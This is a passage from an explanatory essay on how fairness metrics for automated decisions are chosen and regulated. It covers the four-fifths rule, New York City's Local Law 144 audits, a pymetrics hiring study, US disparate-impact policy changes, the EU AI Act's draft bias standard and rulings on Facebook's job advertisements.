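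Other studies have produced mixed results. According to Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), a slim majority in one experiment on bail preferred equal false positive rates. In another experiment, on hiring, people considered equal opportunity and equalised odds fairer than demographic parity. The experiments differed in both the decision and the method, so it is hard to tell which explains the results.

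Kandul and colleagues also tested whether guidance changes people's choices. Participants imagined working for an employment agency that offers job coaching to unemployed people. The coaching costs $10,000 and helps only some of them find work. The same predictions looked fairer by some metrics than by others.

| Metric | White job seekers | Black job seekers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 77% | 72% | 5 points |
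| Places for people whom coaching would help | 78% | 69% | 9 points |
| Places for all job seekers | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Successful places, out of all job seekers | 69% | 46% | 23 points |

Some participants received guidance that asked them to consider how much people would gain from the programme and who deserved a place. They chose different metrics from participants without this guidance. Surveys that don't ask people to think through these questions may therefore miss what people would choose on reflection, although the wording of the guidance could also influence their choices.

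People's judgements of fairness may also depend on why a gap between groups exists. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 participants rated models that either made performance equal across groups or kept existing differences. Their ratings depended on how large the differences were and what participants thought had caused them. Standard group metrics don't take causes into account.

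*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that studies like the one by Srivastava and colleagues assume people are good judges of fairness. A popular metric could still be unfair, especially to a minority whom the majority dislikes. Surveys are better evidence of which standards people will accept than of which are fair. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari later proposed asking people to make comparisons for each context and combining their answers into a definition of fairness, because they think no ready-made definition is enough. This would give the public a say, but someone would still have to decide whom to ask and how to combine conflicting answers.

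### Picking whichever metric looks best

If organisations can choose their own metric, they may choose the one that makes them look best. The lender in the loan example could truthfully advertise equal precision, equal accuracy and calibrated scores, and never mention that creditworthy people in group B are much less likely to get a loan.

Having more metrics makes it easier to find one that an unfair system passes. Suppose such a system has an 80% chance of failing any particular metric. A developer who tries seven unrelated metrics has a 79% chance of finding at least one that the system passes. Real metrics are related, so the true figure would differ, but developers can also try different groups, thresholds and ways of measuring the gap.

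Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering the main outcome of a trial before they collect the data. A lender could likewise choose its metric and publish its reasons before testing. It would also need to specify the groups, the decision threshold and the largest acceptable gap, since changing any of these could change the result. If it then failed the test, it couldn't switch to another metric without anyone noticing.

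Amsterdam's pilot shows the benefit of choosing a metric in advance. When the bias reversed on new applications, the city couldn't easily dismiss the result. But the city had not planned to test for bias against parents. Organisations should therefore publish other common metrics alongside the one they chose.

Choosing a metric in advance doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Developers can often guess which metric their software will pass. As Fleisher notes, machine learning often produces calibrated scores without special effort, so a lender could register calibration as its metric and be fairly confident of passing. A developer could also adjust the software until it passes. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so the two biases cancel out in the results. Someone independent therefore needs to judge the reasons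 for choosing a metric, and ideally examine how the system makes its decisions.

### Comparing systems and bringing claims

Another objection is that nobody can compare two lenders if one reports equal opportunity and the other reports demographic parity. But if the metric depends on the decision, lenders that make the same kind of decision should use the same metric, and a regulator could choose it for all of them. Comparing a lender with a court would still be difficult, but a customer choosing a bank doesn't need to.

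The reply is weaker if organisations can define their own context. A lender might claim that small business loans are a special case, then that loans to new businesses are another, until there are no competitors left to compare it with. A regulator would have to decide which differences between decisions justify a different metric.

People who bring discrimination claims have a related problem, since a company could answer each of their statistics with a different one. Wachter and colleagues propose baseline evidence to avoid this.

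Another solution is to standardise the data but not the metric. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, a company could publish the number of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in each group. A claimant could use these to calculate any of the selection and error rates discussed here, and both sides could argue from the same facts about which rate matters. This would work for a tool whose predictions can all be checked later. But a lender doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid, so a rejected applicant might have little more than the selection rates to rely on.

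## How laws, technical standards and auditors settle the choice

A regulator that doesn't want companies to pick whichever metric makes them look best has two options. It can prescribe one metric for everyone, as US agencies did for employment in 1978 and New York City did for hiring software in 2021. Or it can leave the metric open and set rules for how companies choose it, test it and record their reasons, which is the approach the EU is taking.

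### The four-fifths rule

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule or test has unequal effects that the employer can't justify or could have avoided. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both, according to Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*.

In 1978, four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how to recognise disparate impact. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* lists them as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which uses the formula

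impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

A ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. If the loan example were about job offers, group B's ratio would be 25% ÷ 50% = 0.5. The employer would have to make at least 40 offers to group B, instead of 25, to reach 0.8.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this a judicial rule of thumb. It makes selection rates a form of default evidence, but failing it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can still show that its test is job-related and necessary for the business. Passing isn't a complete defence either, since under the guidelines a smaller gap can still count against the employer if it is both statistically and practically significant.

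The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. Suppose an employer has 10 applicants from each of two groups and tosses a coin to decide on each one. Although the employer isn't discriminating, there is a 56% chance that one group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's. With 100 applicants in each group, the chance is still about one in nine.

Investigators can reduce such false alarms by also requiring statistical significance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the standard test

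z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. They count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

| Employer | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan example | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 | 3.65 |
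| Small firm | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Large firm | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | 12.8 |

Only the loan example fails both tests. The small firm rightly passes the combined test, since one more offer to group B would have brought its ratio up to 0.8. But it would also have passed if it had selected just one person from group B, because z would have been only 1.95. The large firm passes too, although it selected 900 fewer people from group B and chance can't explain the gap.

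### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in November 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the auditor must at least calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

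Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although the published figure might help someone sue under other laws.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes this metric as practical because it doesn't require data on outcomes, but "both limited and misleading" as the only test of fairness.

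Many tools give candidates a score instead of a yes or no, so the city needed a version of the ratio for scores. It first proposed comparing each group's average score, then switched to the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither version can reliably detect bias, because both ignore differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

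For example, suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. Half of group A scores 90 and half scores 10, while half of group B scores 60 and half scores 40. The average is 50 in both groups, and half of each group scores above the overall median, so both versions show perfect equality. But if an employer interviews the 50 highest scorers, all of them will be from group A.

The law also doesn't specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring process around it. If recruiters choose from a list that the software has ranked, the two audits could give different results. Some auditors have added requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for Local Law 144 that also examines how a company governs its tool and assesses its risks. The audit's developers don't think a disparate impact analysis is rigorous enough without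 these checks.

### Who complies and who checks

Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. If an employer hasn't published an audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, doesn't use such software or has concluded that the law doesn't cover it. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls this "null compliance". An employer with a poor ratio has the most to gain from concluding that the law doesn't cover it, so published audits may show better results than hiring tools in general would.

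The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

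### A tool that passes overall and fails job by job

Better enforcement wouldn't help if the published ratio doesn't show the disparity. Bommasani and colleagues studied software from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from randomly chosen other players, then recommends applicants who play like those employees.

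Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had combined all the positions and found no gap that would prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they combined the positions, but got a different result when they examined each one separately.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
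|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions combined | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions combined | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The positions with adverse impact received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

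In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained how the average can mislead. A model might favour one group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. Suppose each job attracts 100 applicants from each of two groups. The model recommends 60 from the first group and 40 from the second for the warehouse, and the reverse for finance. The overall impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.67. At Berkeley, by contrast, a large overall gap mostly disappeared within departments.

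The federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. New York's guidance describes an audit in which a vendor supplies data from several employers, but doesn't specify whether the auditor should separate the positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors always separate them.

Separating the positions leaves fewer applicants in each comparison, so the researchers counted only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. That left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. They also corrected for false alarms from running hundreds of tests. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They think their figures are too low, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race.

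The study doesn't show that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. An employer could still try to prove that playing these games well predicts good work, and the researchers didn't test whether it does.

They also found that 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation at all, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the decisions had been independent at the vendor's average rejection rate. One reason is that applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so their results carry over from one employer to the next. No impact ratio would detect this problem, because each employer could have equal selection rates while the same individuals failed everywhere.

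### US policy on disparate impact since 2025

The federal government was giving up on enforcing disparate-impact liability while researchers were improving how they measure disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected this liability on the grounds that it creates a presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department published a legal opinion concluding that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer can justify a test by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A challenger must prove that the test directly caused the gap between groups and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces a smaller gap.

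Other agencies followed:

- On 30 June, the EEOC withdrew two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
- In July, the Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. It kept the requirement that hiring tests relate to the job.
- In August, the Federal Trade Commission said it would no longer bring discrimination cases based on disparate impact, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
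- On 8 December, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the commission had used these data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review in October. The law firm Ogletree notes that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. In early December, the guidelines still appeared to be formally in place for private employers.

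Title VII hasn't changed, since an agency can't amend a statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that people can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, including under state law. In the best-known case about hiring software, Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to its clients. Dunham reports that the judge has allowed Workday to be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because it screens applicants for its clients. Local Law 144 also remains in force and has its own instructions for calculating impact ratios.

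The Justice Department's worry about pressure on employers has some basis. An employer afraid of a ratio below 0.8 can raise it by choosing candidates by race, just as a lender can equalise its selection rates by turning away people who would repay. But the guidelines treat a low ratio as a reason to examine a test, and an employer can defend a good test. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the purpose of the law is to find out whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows thinks this matters more now that software can reject people for reasons the employer can't explain.

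Under the Justice Department's opinion, employers would rarely have to answer that question in any detail. A tool that predicted job performance only slightly better than chance might well count as "useful". The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a gap in selection rates is evidence of, and a better formula wouldn't resolve it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to manage their training and testing data in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must look for possible sources of bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce certain kinds of bias. The article doesn't specify a fairness metric or set a limit on the gap between groups.

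Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act (Davis and Schmidt, 2025, *Standardised bias?*). Companies therefore have a strong incentive to follow the standards, though they may comply with the Act in other ways. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, including procedures for detecting bias.

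They could draw on ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021), which CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2023. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. Its section on measuring bias begins with the table of true and false positives and negatives. It then covers equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates), followed by a short section on other metrics. Predictive parity and calibration don't have their own sections, although the maker of COMPAS and its defenders relied on them.

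TR 24027 also covers causes of bias that a metric might miss, such as labelling errors, missing data and Simpson's paradox. It places the choice of acceptance criteria at the start of a system's life, before anyone designs the software. But a list of metrics doesn't help a provider whose system passes one of them and fails another. Davis and Schmidt think the documents that CEN and CENELEC issued in 2024 also avoid the disputed questions of what counts as bias and how to correct it.

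### What the draft European standard requires

A new standard, prEN 18283, goes further. CEN and CENELEC opened a draft for public comment in October 2026. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it covers bias in data as well as bias that comes from the design of an algorithm. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it would require. The draft accepts that a system can't do as well as possible on every metric at once, so the provider has to follow a procedure:

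1. Identify the groups at risk, starting with the traits in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Decide how large an error to tolerate, before testing the system.
4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing its effects in the real world is only a recommendation.
5. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

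Article 21 covers social origin and property as well as sex, race, religion, disability and age, so in the first step a lender might have to consider poor applicants, whom the EU's equality directives don't protect.

Suppose the lender in the loan example followed this procedure. It might reasonably decide that the main risk is that creditworthy people in group B will miss out on loans, choose equal opportunity as its metric and tolerate a gap of 5 percentage points. Its software would fail, because the gap is 23 points. But the lender could also reasonably decide that the main risk is giving people in group B loans they are less able to repay, and choose predictive parity, in which case the gap would be zero and the software would pass.

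The draft is stricter about uncertainty. Napolitano explains that a provider has to show that its system is acceptable, whereas in an ordinary significance test the system is presumed acceptable until the data prove otherwise. This matters most for small samples, which count against the provider under the draft but protect the employer under the four-fifths rule combined with a significance test. The lender's precision is 80% in both groups, but with only 50 loans in one group and 25 in the other, the gap of zero has a margin of error of about 19 points. To show that the true gap was below 5 points, the lender would need roughly 500 loans in each group.

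### Whether providers should choose

The table compares the three approaches.

| | Four-fifths rule | Local Law 144 | Draft prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of selection rates, or of shares scoring above the median | Provider chooses one for each risk |
| Cut-off | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | None | Provider sets it before testing |
| Who does the test | Employers, investigators and people bringing claims | Independent auditor | Usually the provider |
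| Who sees the result | Those involved in an investigation or lawsuit | The public | The provider and the authorities |

Napolitano's main criticism is that the people affected won't see a provider's choices. They have some rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose, why, what bias it found or how much bias it considers acceptable. A job applicant rejected by software because of a badly chosen threshold may never find out that they had grounds to challenge the decision.

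Most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit also don't need an outside audit before they sell their software. They assess their own compliance and can declare that a system isn't high-risk. New York has a similar problem, since employers there decide whether the law covers them, but outsiders can at least see which employers have published an audit.

Even the draft's scope gives companies some influence over what counts as a problem. According to DIN, it includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", where a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A lender using software to maximise profit might not regard a gap between groups in loans to creditworthy people as unwanted.

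There is still a good case for leaving the metric open. As Davis and Schmidt point out, organisations use AI in so many settings that a standards body risks writing a standard too vague to help or too rigid to fit. A provider usually knows more than a committee in Brussels about what its system is for and how its mistakes affect people. General rules also go out of date more slowly, and standards bodies can revise the details faster than legislators can amend a law.

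Davis and Schmidt also doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle moral questions that the legislature left open, because their expertise is mainly technical. In January 2025, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to seek expertise in fundamental rights, which might improve the standards but wouldn't give the two bodies' members a democratic mandate. This is a reason for a standard not to impose a metric, but it doesn't justify letting a provider decide alone, since a lender has even less of a mandate and stands to profit from the choice.

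Fixing the metric and tolerance before testing limits selective reporting, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a metric that is easy to satisfy. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to read the company's justification for its choice and be able to reject it. Publishing the bias profile would let rejected applicants, researchers and competitors do this, in addition to the authorities, without requiring everyone to use the same metric.

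### Facebook's job advertisements

European equality bodies have ruled on whether algorithms discriminate, even with no prescribed metric. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by sex when choosing who saw job advertisements, and France's equality regulator agreed that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into who saw job advertisements that weren't aimed at either sex. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements for mechanics.

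These percentages are shares of each advertisement's audience, not selection rates. The comparison that the European Court of Justice recommended in *Seymour-Smith* would also require the number of men and women who could have seen each advertisement. But the gaps are so large that these missing numbers hardly matter. If Facebook had equal numbers of male and female users, a woman was about 13 times as likely as a man to see the preschool advertisement. Even if 70% of the users had been women, a woman would have been almost six times as likely to see it, which exceeds any plausible cut-off.

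The harder question was whether Facebook had a good reason for it. Its owner, Meta, told the French regulator that the algorithm tries to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. In terms of fairness metrics, Meta was defending the accuracy of its predictions. If 93% of the people who would click on a preschool advertisement are women, software that showed it to exactly those people would satisfy equalised odds, with clicks as the outcome. There would also be no conditional demographic disparity if a court accepted interest as the attribute to condition on.

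The regulator found discrimination anyway, so it evidently didn't accept predicted interest as a sufficient excuse. This seems right for jobs. Men may be less likely to click on advertisements for preschool teachers partly because few men do the work, and an algorithm that learns from their clicks will help keep their numbers low. Someone who never sees a job advertisement also can't apply. A reader who misses an advertisement for running shoes loses much less, so Meta's comparison leaves out the main difference between the two cases. Meta rejected the French decision.

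Both regulators could manage without a metric partly because Global Witness had collected the evidence and the gaps were very large. A smaller gap would have been much harder to judge. If half of Facebook's users were women, and women had made up 55% of an advertisement's audience, men would have been 0.82 times as likely as women to see it. That ratio would pass the four-fifths rule, but a regulator with no agreed cut-off would still have to decide whether the gap was too large.
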